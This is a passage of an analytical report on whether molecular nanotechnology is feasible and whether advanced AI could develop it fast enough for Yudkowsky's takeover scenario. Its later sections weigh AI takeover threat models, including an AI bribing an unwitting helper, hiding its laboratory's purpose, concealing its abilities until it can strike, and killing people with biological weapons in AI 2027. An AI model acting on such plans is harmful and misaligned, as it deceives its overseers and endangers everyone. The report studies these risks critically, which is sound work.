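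The joints in the DNA rings are far too flexible to meet Drexler's requirements. Thermal motion would spread the tip position of a 10-nanometre arm on such a joint by about 2 nanometres. The arm's sideways stiffness would be about 0.001 N/m, ten thousand times less than that of the 10 N/m arm considered earlier. Better designs can add more joints and triangular bracing, and a solid block of origami is much stiffer than the connection between two blocks. But a loose DNA arm could not be expected to place a carbon dimer on a chosen atom rather than its neighbour.

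Enzymes manage precise chemistry with soft materials because they surround the reacting molecules and hold them from several sides, rather than reaching across a gap. An enzyme works only on molecules that fit its pocket, so each new reaction needs a new pocket. Water must also not interfere with the reaction, and no known enzyme builds diamond.

Self-assembly doesn't control every feature of the product either. Jones gives the example of vesicles, tiny closed bags of fatty molecules or polymers. The molecules determine the thickness of a vesicle's wall but hardly affect its size, so a batch usually contains many sizes. To make uniform vesicles, his colleagues first divided the polymer film into equal patches on a patterned surface. Much practical work combines self-assembly with other methods in this way.

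Self-assembly in liquid can also arrange hard parts made elsewhere. In *High-Yield Assembly of Plasmon-Coupled Nanodiamonds via DNA Origami for Tailored Emission* (2025), researchers attached fluorescent nanodiamonds to rods of DNA origami. In the best area they imaged, 58% of the rods carried a nanodiamond. Across all three areas, the figure was 44% for that design and only 9% for an earlier version of the rod. The DNA controls where each nanodiamond goes but doesn't rearrange the atoms inside it.

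### Would covalent machines outdo biology?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that biology is far from the physical limits and that machinery with dense covalent bonds could greatly outperform it. The fullest version of this argument is on the web page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the page, van der Waals forces, which are weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, hold folded proteins together much like "static cling" and are tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in iron or diamond.

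The page also explains why evolution would favor the weaker material. Every protein began as a copying error in an earlier one. Small changes to a weakly folded chain often produce another chain that works, while changes to a rigid network of strong bonds would more often produce something useless. Natural selection is also unlikely to produce features that need several changes at once. According to the page, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel in only three known cases, all molecular.

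The page describes Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell as an example of what engineers might do instead. The cell is a diamond or sapphire-like pressure vessel about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Freitas calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but proposed filling it to only 1,000. At that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this exact design may not work and that building it is "another matter entirely".

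Critics object that the contrast with biology is wrong, because biology uses covalent bonds everywhere. These bonds link each amino acid in a protein chain to the next, and in some proteins, such as the keratin in hair and nails, extra covalent bonds between sulfur atoms tie the folded chain together. The folded shape depends heavily on hydrogen bonds and on the tendency of oily parts to avoid water, not just on van der Waals forces. Wood and bone also contain strong bonds. The web page mentions most of these exceptions, some in footnotes, but "static cling" is a misleading description of a protein.

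The correction doesn't refute the argument, though. A material usually fails at its weakest connections. A boiled egg sets because heat unfolds its proteins without having to break their covalent backbones. Diamond has no such weak connections, so a microscopic diamond machine, if anyone could build one, could be much harder and more heat-resistant than anything made of protein.

The critics argue more convincingly that weak bonds are often useful. Many enzymes change shape around the molecules they work on, hold them with weak forces and release the product easily, which avoids the sticky fingers problem. A cell can also cut a damaged protein back into amino acids and reuse them, whereas damaged diamond would have to be taken apart atom by atom. Chemists use some small, rigid molecules as catalysts, so flexibility isn't always essential. But anyone who replaces protein with diamond has to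 find other ways to do what weak bonds make easy.

Jones went further in Physics World, arguing that billions of years of evolution have highly optimized life for the physics of this scale. Constant thermal motion and strong surface forces would hinder a miniature submarine, but cells exploit both. He concluded that it would be very hard to make tiny organisms better than nature's. That seems right for organisms that live in water and eat what bacteria eat, but less convincing for environments and materials that evolution never used. Aeroplanes, for example, fly faster than any bird, although they need fuel, runways and factories and can't reproduce.

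Yudkowsky is probably right that stronger machines are physically possible, and his critics are right that machines need more than strength. Neither argument shows that anyone can build the diamond version. Freitas could calculate the bursting pressure of a flawless diamond shell from known properties of diamond, but the calculation doesn't show how to place the shell's atoms.

### From wet tools to dry machines

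Biology already makes molecular machines, so perhaps it could also make the first tools for building harder ones, as Drexler proposed in 1981. Ribosomes would make designed proteins, which would position and join other building blocks to make stiffer tools. Those tools would make even stiffer ones, until some later generation could work in a vacuum and build diamond.

Organisms already carry out the early part of such a sequence. Their ribosomes make only protein, but the proteins then control the growth of bone, shell and wood. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this as evidence that the products of ribosomes could lead to more precise tools and stronger materials. Yudkowsky also describes the route in stages, in a passage quoted in the discussion of titotal's essay. An AI would order proteins from commercial laboratories and mix them to make something like an artificial ribosome that responds to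 sound. This device would make a second stage of nanotechnology, which would make a third, which would make the diamond-like machinery. He gives some detail about the first stage but none about the second and third, which would have to move from assembly in water to building with diamond.

In his six challenges on Soft Machines, Jones objected that the route joins "two completely incompatible environments, and two incompatible design philosophies". He didn't see how it could happen, though he said nobody could judge it properly without a concrete proposal. A loaded carbon tool would react with water immediately. A protein taken into a vacuum loses the water that keeps it flexible, and often its working shape. A designer who relies on thermal motion to deliver and sort parts would have to start again for machines in which thermal motion is a nuisance.

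The objection is strong against a direct jump, in which a protein machine holds a bare carbon dimer, but weaker against a route with intermediate steps. Jones's own 2009 paper describes how collagen, the tough fibre in skin and tendon, starts as a soluble molecule that assembles in water and then undergoes chemical changes that make it insoluble. One of his readers had earlier mentioned a proposal by Chris Phoenix and Tihamer Toth-Fejel to assemble silsesquioxanes, small cubes of silicon and oxygen with organic groups at the corners. These blocks are harder than protein, and assembling them doesn't require bare carbon radicals. They might serve as an intermediate material, but someone would still have to show that machines made of them could carry out the next step.

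Chemists made CBN's capped tools in solution, and the tools then performed mechanosynthesis in a vacuum, so they have already made the transition from wet to dry. But a large, conventionally engineered microscope moved them. The wet route has to replace that microscope with an arm that assembles in a liquid, survives drying and is stiff enough to aim the tools.

Proponents can choose between two routes. Freitas's direct route starts with a microscope tip that gives good control over single atoms, but it requires a way to get from one tip to 5 × 10^15. Drexler's preferred route starts with enormous numbers of molecules, but it requires stiffer materials and a way to move assembly out of water. Jones was probably too pessimistic if he meant that no series of materials could connect the two, but twenty years later nobody has demonstrated one that reaches diamond.

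### Which products suit which method?

Liquid assembly is the better method when people need very many copies of a small structure and can accept some defective ones. Jones expected the most compelling uses to be in medicine, including drug delivery, sensors and tissue repair, where the product has to work in water. He also pointed to cheap uses in household and personal-care products, and to materials for batteries, fuel cells and solar cells, where making a nanostructure by the tonne matters more than the position of each atom. Even if mechanosynthesis worked, it would have little to offer in most of these markets, because a sealed diamond factory would be an expensive way to make structures that assemble themselves in a vat.

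Self-assembly in liquid can't replace atom-by-atom assembly when the product must have a continuous network of strong bonds in a chosen, irregular pattern. Such products include gears, high-pressure vessels, arms accurate to within a tenth of a nanometre, and any parts that must keep their shape in a furnace or a vacuum. Plain diamond doesn't require either method, since industry already grows it from hot gas. Drexler's proposal is therefore hardest to replace for complicated machine parts made of diamond, which are also the products for which it is least proven.

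## Could advanced AI develop the technology quickly?

Enthusiasts have been predicting molecular nanotechnology for three decades, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler's ballpark figure, as of 1995, was 2015. Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010". titotal, who quotes this passage, also describes the Nanofactory Collaboration's timeline, which scheduled mechanosynthesis on diamond, programmable assembly and massively parallel assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. As of late 2026, nobody is known to have achieved even the first step, mechanosynthesis on diamond.

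Mihail Roco, a senior adviser to the US National Science Foundation, was also optimistic. The Nanofactory Collaboration quotes him as writing in 2006 that systems of interacting molecular devices would emerge after 2015–2020. He expected nanorobotic systems to take 10 to 30 years, which would put their arrival between 2016 and 2036.

Proponents can partly blame a lack of money. The Collaboration's projection assumed ideal funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. Participants actually contributed time and equipment that the Collaboration valued at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or about $4 million in ten years. But money wasn't the only obstacle, since Moriarty's team had $3 million for five years of experiments and still gave up on diamond.

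### Sixty years at what rate?

In 2023 titotal guessed that Drexler-style nanotechnology would take at least 60 years "at the current rate of research", if it ever came. That rate was close to zero before CBN published its experiments, so the rate he assumed is out of date, though his estimate may still be right.

The 2026 results also change part of the argument behind it. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and that routinely picking up and dropping an atom was much harder than pushing atoms across a surface. CBN's tools now release carbon routinely, at least at 4 kelvin, though chemists load them in advance and the products are still flat. titotal had also remarked that the earlier theorists might have found something experimentally useful if they had studied silicon as well as carbon. This was a good guess,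 since CBN succeeded by putting carbon on silicon.

CBN's largest published pattern has 18 carbon atoms, and Drexler's arm has four million. The record would reach four million in about 18 years if it doubled every year, or 53 years if it doubled every three years. Nobody has enough data to choose between these rates. Even at four million atoms, CBN could build only one arm, and a factory would require more than that.

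Funding could also change the rate. Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy around 2015 that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. That is roughly 40 times what the Collaboration's members contributed in its first decade. *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006), a web page since updated, lists a research proposal for a complete nanofactory programme that Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2008 but published only in 2025.

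All these forecasts assume that people do the research. An AI that could do much of it might speed up four kinds of work: designing tools and machines, simulating them, testing them in a laboratory, and scaling up from one working device to a factory. It would probably help most with design, since an AI can propose thousands of tools in the time a chemist takes to sketch one. But most of those tools won't work, and the ones that will still have to be identified.

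### Why simulation can't simply replace experiment

Quantum mechanics in principle predicts the outcome of every reaction in this report, but nobody can solve its equations exactly for more than a few atoms. The function that describes n electrons depends on 3n coordinates, because each electron can be anywhere in three dimensions and its behaviour depends on where all the others are. Two carbon atoms have 12 electrons, so their function depends on 36 coordinates. A crude table with ten values for each coordinate would have 10^36 entries, far more than all the computers on Earth could store. Each additional carbon atom would make the table 10^18 times larger.

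Chemists don't compute such tables, because most of the entries hardly matter. Still, every known method that guarantees an exact answer on an ordinary computer requires an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the size of the molecule. Computer scientists have good reasons to think that no algorithm avoids this in general, so a more intelligent designer would also have to approximate.

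Approximate methods can handle larger systems but are less accurate. Doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computing required by about 128 with coupled cluster theory, which chemists often use as a benchmark, and by about eight with density functional theory. Density functional theory needs less computing largely because the electron density depends on three coordinates, however many electrons there are. The density determines the energy in principle, but nobody knows the exact formula, so every program uses an approximate one.

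The approximate formulas are least reliable for breaking bonds, which is where mechanosynthesis most needs them. When a bond breaks, the two electrons shared between the atoms may end up on different atoms. Common formulas tend to spread such electrons out too much, so many of them underestimate reaction barriers. When a tool pulls away from a surface, several bonds stretch at once, and a small error in the calculation for one can change which bond is predicted to break first.

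Machine learning makes these calculations much faster. Researchers run density functional theory on many atomic arrangements and train a model to predict the energy and forces from the atoms' positions. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a training set of more than 100 million such calculations. The laboratory said that models trained on such data can give results of the same quality about 10,000 times faster. At that speed, the 2006 germanium-tool simulations would take about ten processor hours instead of 100,000, so researchers could repeat each simulated pull thousands of times rather than a few.

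However, a model trained on density functional theory also learns the theory's errors. It can fail badly on arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data, and half-broken bonds are rare in ordinary training data because atoms pass through them so quickly. Even Pedretti and Righi's model, which was made for diamond surfaces, gets some energy barriers wrong. Researchers can improve such models by adding examples of breaking bonds to the training data and checking small examples with more accurate methods. An AI could do much of this without a laboratory.

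CBN's work suggests that simulation can already find a reaction's likely product. Cowie and colleagues modelled the reacting atoms with density functional theory and their surroundings with a method that takes less computation, and the model gave the intended product for both single dimers and four-carbon chains. For the chain, the intended arrangement was more stable than the alternatives by over 2 eV, far more than the usual error in such calculations. But the simulations gave no reliable error rate, because they covered only one of several ways the tool's legs might be attached and the team couldn't explain nearly half of the failures.

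titotal concluded that better theory would not make experiments unnecessary. This still seems right, although his description of AI as mainly a help with coding and grant applications dates from 2023 and is well behind what AI can do now. A designer can also work around the limits of simulation by choosing reactions with a wide margin. CBN's removal of hydrogen has such a margin, so a typical error in the calculation doesn't change which product is favoured. Its carbon placements don't, so only an experiment can give a trustworthy answer.

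### How fast can a laboratory go?

In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University reported an automated laboratory that collected at least ten times as much data as earlier designs by measuring reactions continuously as they flowed through a tube. These are large gains, but both systems worked with liquids that robots can mix and measure in minutes, and neither had to prepare an atomically clean surface.

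In their silicon experiments, Barrera and colleagues heat the sample to 650 °C for several hours to drive off gas, then to 1,200 °C for at least five minutes, and let it cool for at least 20 minutes. The tool molecules come from a small heated container that needs at least half an hour to settle, and depositing them takes another five minutes. The sample then goes into a microscope cooled with liquid helium to 4.4 kelvin. A robot could do all this at night and at weekends, but it couldn't make the gas leave the silicon much sooner.

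Once the sample is in place, the work goes faster, because each sample holds many tools. Barrera and colleagues point out that different kinds of molecules could image the same site, so researchers might also be able to test several tool designs on one sample. Repeating a known reaction takes minutes, while trying a new tool takes days if the molecule already exists and probably weeks if chemists have to make it first.

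AI can also help with the microscope. titotal cites Moriarty's suggestions that machine learning could classify images, prepare tips and position atoms. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's system for manipulating single molecules is an early example of the last. If software could interpret partial scans, each placement might take seconds, which would make low error rates much easier to measure. At 20 minutes per placement, one microscope would take 114 years to achieve the three million successes needed to show that a reaction fails less than once in a million attempts. A thousand microscopes working at that rate would take six weeks. One microscope taking ten seconds per placement would need about a year.

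Finding out why an experiment failed is harder to automate. In titotal's example, a colleague has been accidentally contaminating the samples. The simulation would not reveal this, and an AI would need enough sensors and control samples to notice it. A fully automated laboratory might have fewer such accidents, but someone would have to build it first.

### From one arm to a factory

A single device placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. Phoenix's design therefore combines large numbers of production modules, each containing several thousand devices.

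Going from one arm to the 5 × 10^15 arms in Drexler's factory takes about 52 doublings. At the 1,000 seconds per doubling that Drexler estimated for GiveWell, this would take less than 15 hours. An early machine would be much slower. If it placed one dimer per second, copying an arm of two million dimers would take 23 days, and 52 doublings would take more than three years.

The first arm is a bigger problem, because no earlier arm exists to build it. A laboratory microscope that takes 20 minutes per placement would need 76 years to place two million dimers, even without errors. A thousand microscopes could share the work only if the arm came in separate parts and something could join them. AI can speed up the doubling by designing a faster machine, but it must first have one built with slow tools. titotal points out that the AI can't use nanotechnology to build the laboratories it needs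 to invent nanotechnology.

### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, agreed with titotal that ordinary human research probably wouldn't produce the technology within our lifetimes. But he thought titotal's essay had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person) could do so in a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he thought, they would probably have better ways to take over the world.

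Their estimates, all from 2023, agree in some places and differ enormously in others:

| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose diamond-based nanofactory is possible in principle | about 80% | 0–10% |
| Something self-copying and more impressive than existing life is possible in some material | about 95% | over 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build a powerful nanofactory-like system within a few years | about 50% | thinks not, but gives no figure |
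| That system would be made of diamond | about 5% | gives no figure |

Both men called their numbers guesses. Kokotajlo's 80% and 5% are compatible because they are probabilities of different claims. He thought diamond might be the best material in theory but would take several orders of magnitude more research than a material that was good enough, so the superintelligences would probably build something else first.

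Kokotajlo and titotal both think a diamond factory is unlikely to arrive quickly. Kokotajlo put the probability at 5% at most, and titotal's can't be above 10%, because he gave at most a 10% chance that such a factory is possible at all. They disagree about whether diamond factories are possible in principle and about how soon an AI could build something else.

On whether diamond factories are possible in principle, titotal argued that a single unworkable step would ruin the whole process, and he cited two problems already found, tools that stick together and stray hydrogen. But an unworkable step rules out only one design, and diamond factories would be impossible only if every alternative failed too. CBN's iodine caps have also since dealt with both problems in the laboratory. His range therefore looks too low, though the evidence doesn't support Kokotajlo's 80% either.

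Kokotajlo's answer leaves out a drawback of switching to another material. Another commenter, Muireall, noted that diamond's main advantage is its stiffness, which is supposed to make assembly deterministic. Machines made of softer materials would work more like living cells and would need a whole set of mechanisms for repair and recycling. They could be impressive, but they might not be easier to design, and Drexler's calculations of speed and accuracy would no longer apply.

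To estimate how soon, Kokotajlo proposed thinking in orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much more research the technology needs, so he would spread the probability widely, for example by giving each tenfold increase in effort a 5% chance of being enough if the previous ones were not. After k such increases, the chance of success is

1 − 0.95^k

CBN has published fewer than 800 counted operations. A thousand microscopes, each making a placement every 20 minutes, would carry out about 26 million a year, between four and five orders of magnitude more. By this rule, that increase gives a chance of about 21%, and reaching 50% would take between 13 and 14 orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo offered the 5% only as an example, and superintelligences would also have far more insight and simulation. But his 50% requires either a much higher chance per order of magnitude or an enormous increase in something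 other than experiments.

titotal replied that experiments would be the bottleneck. If the AI relies on people in laboratories, the work goes at human speed. If it wants to do without them, it needs a specialized automated laboratory, and people would have to build that too, which he thought would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people could simply carry out the AI's instructions, without having to understand them or decide anything. With the help of an obedient country, he thought, superintelligences might finish an automated laboratory in under a year, or a couple of years at most. titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would exist in his lifetime, or that they would cooperate if they did. He thought the physical infrastructure alone could easily take more than a year.

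Kokotajlo also argued that someone reasoning like titotal in 1600 would have dismissed cars and aircraft as impossible. titotal answered that a forecast of "at least 100 years" would have been correct. Kokotajlo replied that research speeds up. The world economy took something like 600 years to double around 1600 and takes about 20 years now, so "at least a hundred years" then would correspond to "at least 3 years" today. This is a fair warning against assuming a constant rate of research. But economic growth is a weak guide to how fast one technology will develop, and the comparison leaves out the many ideas from 1600 that never worked.

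Ben Snodin, who collects resources on the risks of advanced nanotechnology, took a middle position. He expected an AI-accelerated world to develop the technology relatively late compared with other inventions, because it is so hard, but thought it might still arrive soon in calendar time.

### When design takes no time

Suppose an AI designs every experiment instantly and interprets every result perfectly, but each cycle of preparing a sample, testing a new tool or part and measuring the outcome still takes T = 3 days. That is optimistic if chemists have to make a new molecule each time. If the whole programme needs N cycles, P microscopes can work in parallel and no experiment depends on another, the programme would take TN/P days.

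But some experiments do depend on others. Nobody can test a gear before a tool exists that can build it, and the result of one test often determines what the next one should be. If the longest chain of experiments that must follow one another has D steps, the programme takes at least TD days, however many microscopes there are. The total time is therefore at least the larger of

TN/P and TD

With N = 10,000 cycles, the minimum times are:

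| Microscopes | Longest chain of 100 cycles | Longest chain of 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 years | 82 years |
| 10 | 8 years | 8 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years |

If the chain has 100 steps, a rich company or a government could finish in about a year by buying a hundred microscopes. If it has 1,000 steps, the work would take about eight years, and buying more than ten microscopes wouldn't speed it up. Kokotajlo thought an AI would have better options by around then.

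An AI could shorten the chain by replacing some of the steps with reliable simulations. If simulations replaced nine out of ten steps, the 1,000-step chain would also take ten months. The AI could also run experiments before it knows whether it will need them, but the number of microscopes required grows quickly. If each result leaves ten possible next experiments, covering three steps in advance takes about a thousand experiments. Running experiments early also doesn't work when the next experiment needs an object that the previous one was supposed to produce.

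The same reasoning applies to the 60 years in titotal's forecast. If half of that time is laboratory work that can't be sped up, an AI that did everything else instantly would still need 30 years. It could finish in three years only if the laboratory work made up no more than 5% of the original 60.

Kokotajlo's position therefore depends on a short chain or very good simulation, and titotal's on a long chain that simulation can't shorten much. CBN's experience is slight evidence for a longer chain, at least for reactions that depend on small energy differences. But the company has published its successful tools and not how many designs it tried and dropped. That number would be the best available evidence of how many cycles each new reaction takes.

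## What do the doubts imply for fast AI takeover scenarios?

If an AI needed years of laboratory work to develop molecular nanotechnology, people would have years in which to notice. In the best-known scenario of an AI takeover by nanotechnology, they get no warning at all. Yudkowsky described it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people) to kill everyone. The scenario has five steps:

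1. The AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that sends back proteins.
2. It bribes or persuades someone, who has no idea that an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
3. The proteins form a first-stage nanofactory, which builds the actual nanomachinery.
4. The nanomachinery makes "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air.
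5. These spread around the world on the wind, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer, so that everyone dies at once.

### What the scenario is meant to prove

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that an AI much cleverer than he is would find a plan at least as good. He doesn't predict that events would go this way. Similarly, an amateur who sees a forced win in a chess position can infer that a grandmaster could win from there too, perhaps with different moves, but the inference fails if the amateur's moves don't really win.

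The calculations in *Nanosystems* that Yudkowsky relies on cover only part of the scenario. They estimate how well finished machines would perform. Even if they are right, they don't show how quickly an AI could design the machines, or whether it could build them starting from a beaker of protein.

The AI in this scenario needs only an internet connection and one unwitting helper, so it could avoid the slow and conspicuous work of gathering the factories, weapons and supporters that conquest normally takes. Yudkowsky uses the scenario to support his claim that a sufficiently capable AI could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". If he is right, people couldn't stop such an AI by refusing to work for it or by shutting down power stations. They would also have to make it safe on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

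In the same list, Yudkowsky argues that developers couldn't teach an AI to build nanotechnology safely by trial and error, since a million failed attempts would cost too much. They would have to train it on other tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over. He also imagines a well-behaved AI using nanomachines to destroy the world's advanced computer chips before anyone could build a dangerous rival. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it only to indicate how much power it would take to prevent such a rival. If nanotechnology is out of reach, an AI couldn't use it for an attack or to stop a dangerous rival.

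### Five conditions

A hostile AI could carry out the scenario only if the technology were possible and it could develop the technology quickly, without alarming anyone, on a large enough scale and with the intended effect. Different doubts bear on each condition:

| Condition | Most relevant doubts |
|---|---|
| Possible | Unwanted reactions, parts that bond together, contaminated feedstock |
| Quickly developed | Unreliable simulations, slow experiments that depend on one another |
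| Unnoticed | Need for specialized laboratories and many trials |
| Scaled | Errors in copying, the step from wet assembly to dry machinery |
| Effective | Survival outdoors and inside the body, reaching everyone |

Yudkowsky's scenario requires a machine that is harder to build than Drexler's sealed factory with its purified feedstock. A diamondoid bacterium would have to maintain a vacuum inside itself while floating in damp air, and get its carbon from that air. Only about 0.04% of the molecules in air are carbon dioxide. Oxygen is about 500 times as common, and water vapour is often more than 20 times as common. The Royal Society's doubts about machines that pick atoms out of their surroundings therefore apply directly to these bacteria.

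Energy wouldn't be a serious obstacle. A solid diamond cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 1.8 × 10^11 carbon atoms. Splitting each one from carbon dioxide takes at least 4.1 eV, or about 10^-7 joules for the whole cube. A machine that used 10% of the average daylight falling on one face, at 200 watts per square metre, would collect that much energy in just over an hour and a half. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a calculation by Freitas that machines of about this size, using sunlight and air, could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in less than three days. Both estimates assume that someone could make such machines work.

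Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be "mostly like a cognitive challenge", with a fairly short testing phase. They think a superintelligence could run at least 10,000 times faster than a human mind. At that speed, a three-day experiment would give the AI the equivalent of 82 years to think about the result. But the next experiment would still take three days, and CBN's results on bare silicon suggest that thinking can't replace all the tests.

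Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long the whole programme would take, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Epoch, which studies trends in AI, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch finds it plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but objects that few people have worked out how hard the resulting inventions would be. It proposes picking one technology, specifying the number and abilities of the AIs, and estimating how long they would need. Epoch could think of only one public example, a study of solar power. The 2023 guesses by Kokotajlo and titotal fall short of such an analysis, so confidence on either side is hard to justify.

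If the AI needed a hundred microscopes and a year of experiments, somebody would see them, but the AI might still be able to hide their purpose, because they could look like an ordinary research programme such as CBN's. titotal, however, thought people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt if they bothered to look.

The beaker is supposed to solve the problem of scale, because self-assembly in liquid produces enormous numbers of structures at once. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. Yudkowsky remarks that they have said this less often since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made accurate predictions routine for many natural proteins. But an AI would also have to design new proteins that form a working factory, and then get from that factory to machines that work without water, which nobody has demonstrated.

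The diamond machines would then have to copy themselves. If the solid cube made two copies of itself by placing two atoms at a time, and any misplaced pair ruined a copy, its error rate would have to be below about 8 in a trillion placements. That is nearly ten billion times lower than the rate measured for carbon on silicon. A machine that could tolerate or repair some faults would need less accuracy.

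Finally, the machines would have to reach almost everyone. Air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres, so unless the AI arranged several releases, the machines would have to survive and stay hidden for a long time. But a takeover doesn't require everyone to die in the same second, and an attack that fell well short of Yudkowsky's description could leave the survivors unable to resist.

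### Multiplying the chances

One could put a number on each condition and multiply them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the technology a 50% chance of being possible. If it is possible, they give the AI a 20% chance of developing it quickly and a 50% chance of meeting each of the other three conditions. Multiplying these numbers gives 1.25%.

That answer assumes that, once the technology is possible, meeting one condition doesn't change the chances of meeting another. It probably does, because forgiving chemistry would help with several of them. If many tools and designs worked, the AI would need fewer experiments, attract less attention and make fewer copying errors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chemistry is forgiving, given that the technology is possible at all:

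| Condition, if the technology is possible | Forgiving chemistry (20%) | Unforgiving chemistry (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly developed | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Unnoticed | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Scaled | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Effective | 90% | 40% | 50% |

The averages are the same as before, but the AI meets all four conditions 58% of the time if chemistry is forgiving and only 0.3% of the time if it is unforgiving. Weighting these figures by how likely each case is, then halving the result because the technology may be impossible, gives a chance of about 6%, almost five times the original estimate.

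Dependence can also lower the product. A hurried programme needs more laboratories and equipment, which makes it easier to notice. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of staying unnoticed if it works quickly and a 60% chance if it works slowly. The average is again 50%, but the scenario requires the AI to work quickly, so the product falls to 0.25%. The same separate estimates can therefore give anything from 0.25% to 6%, depending on how the conditions are related.

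A low probability here would also apply to only one scenario. According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, people who expect disaster usually get there by updating on many separate lines of evidence rather than by a deductive argument. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario doesn't address that kind of view.

### Does it have to be diamond?

The usual reply to doubts about diamond machinery is that an AI could use another technology. Around 2013, in the online discussion *For FAI* ("FAI" is short for "friendly AI"), one participant said he had always read Yudkowsky as claiming only that the AI would invent a powerful technology or use existing ones in a new way. He argued that there were a dozen candidates, so at least one would probably work.

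This reply is weaker if the candidate technologies could all fail for the same reason. If each of twelve technologies had an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 93%. But all of them might require the AI to do physical experiments without alarming anyone. If the AI has a 40% chance of managing that, and each technology then has an independent 50% chance of working, each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 40%. Chemical objections to diamond hardly affect the other eleven technologies, but the argument about slow experiments could affect most of them.

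An AI could also gain power with almost no invention, through persuasion, hacking, money, control of weapons, or the robots and factories that people build for it. Biological routes don't need a breakthrough in mechanosynthesis either, because organisms already copy themselves. All these routes have their own difficulties, but the problems with diamond tools aren't a reason to dismiss them.

In Yudkowsky's argument, diamondoid bacteria provide both the weapon and the replacement industry. An AI that killed people with a disease instead would still need someone or something to run the power stations and make the chips. Without the bacteria, the AI would need either a large population of robots or continued human cooperation, and both take time to secure.

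### "More boring ways"

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought the nanotechnology scenario described what would happen if somebody "were magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI" and failed to align it. He expected weaker systems to come first. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he thought, earlier ones would have killed people "in more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research.

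Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that conceals its abilities until it can strike. Christiano answered that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects strongly against systems that hold back. In his view, an AI able to develop molecular nanotechnology would therefore have had predecessors that did something slightly less impressive in public. He also expected AIs to handle large technical projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining those skills, at first alongside many people. If so, developers would not have to go directly from harmless exercises to building nanotechnology.

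This objection to the surprise attack is stronger than the chemical ones, because it would apply even if diamond factories worked perfectly. But it assumes that AI abilities improve fairly gradually and that people see what the most capable systems can do. The second assumption could fail if a company kept its best AI secret, or if an AI held back only on the few tasks that would give it away.

Christiano still thought there was a good chance that AIs would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup that left people little opportunity to resist. He also thought people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were already running on a server farm. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what happens before that point and how much people could learn and do by then.

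### What newer scenarios rely on

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on nanotechnology. He and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that their guess about it "isn't critical to the argument" of the book. In the takeover story in the book's second part, they deliberately give the AI no general ability to do atomically precise manufacturing, whether with ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. They argue that a superintelligence would win even without an overwhelming technological advantage, though they still expect it to have one.

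Molecular machines do appear near the end of the story, in Chapter 9. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the supplement, lists artificial ribosomes and "tiny molecular machines" among that chapter's speculative technologies. The AI in the chapter pushes its technology towards the limits of physical possibility, which Yudkowsky and Soares call their best guess. They also say that the exact technology is difficult to predict and that it doesn't matter how close the AI gets to those limits. A reader who rejects diamond nanotechnology therefore has reason to doubt details of the ending, but would need a separate argument against the case for a takeover.

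The takeover in AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, relies on human trust and ordinary industry. In the version that ends in disaster, a misaligned AI makes itself indispensable to the American government. The United States and China then build robot factories under AI direction, and by the end of 2028 these factories are making a million robots a month. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons. A side note allows for much smaller and faster self-copying systems later, but the takeover doesn't depend on them. One co-author has since said that it was a mistake to leave nanotechnology out of the ending to this extent.

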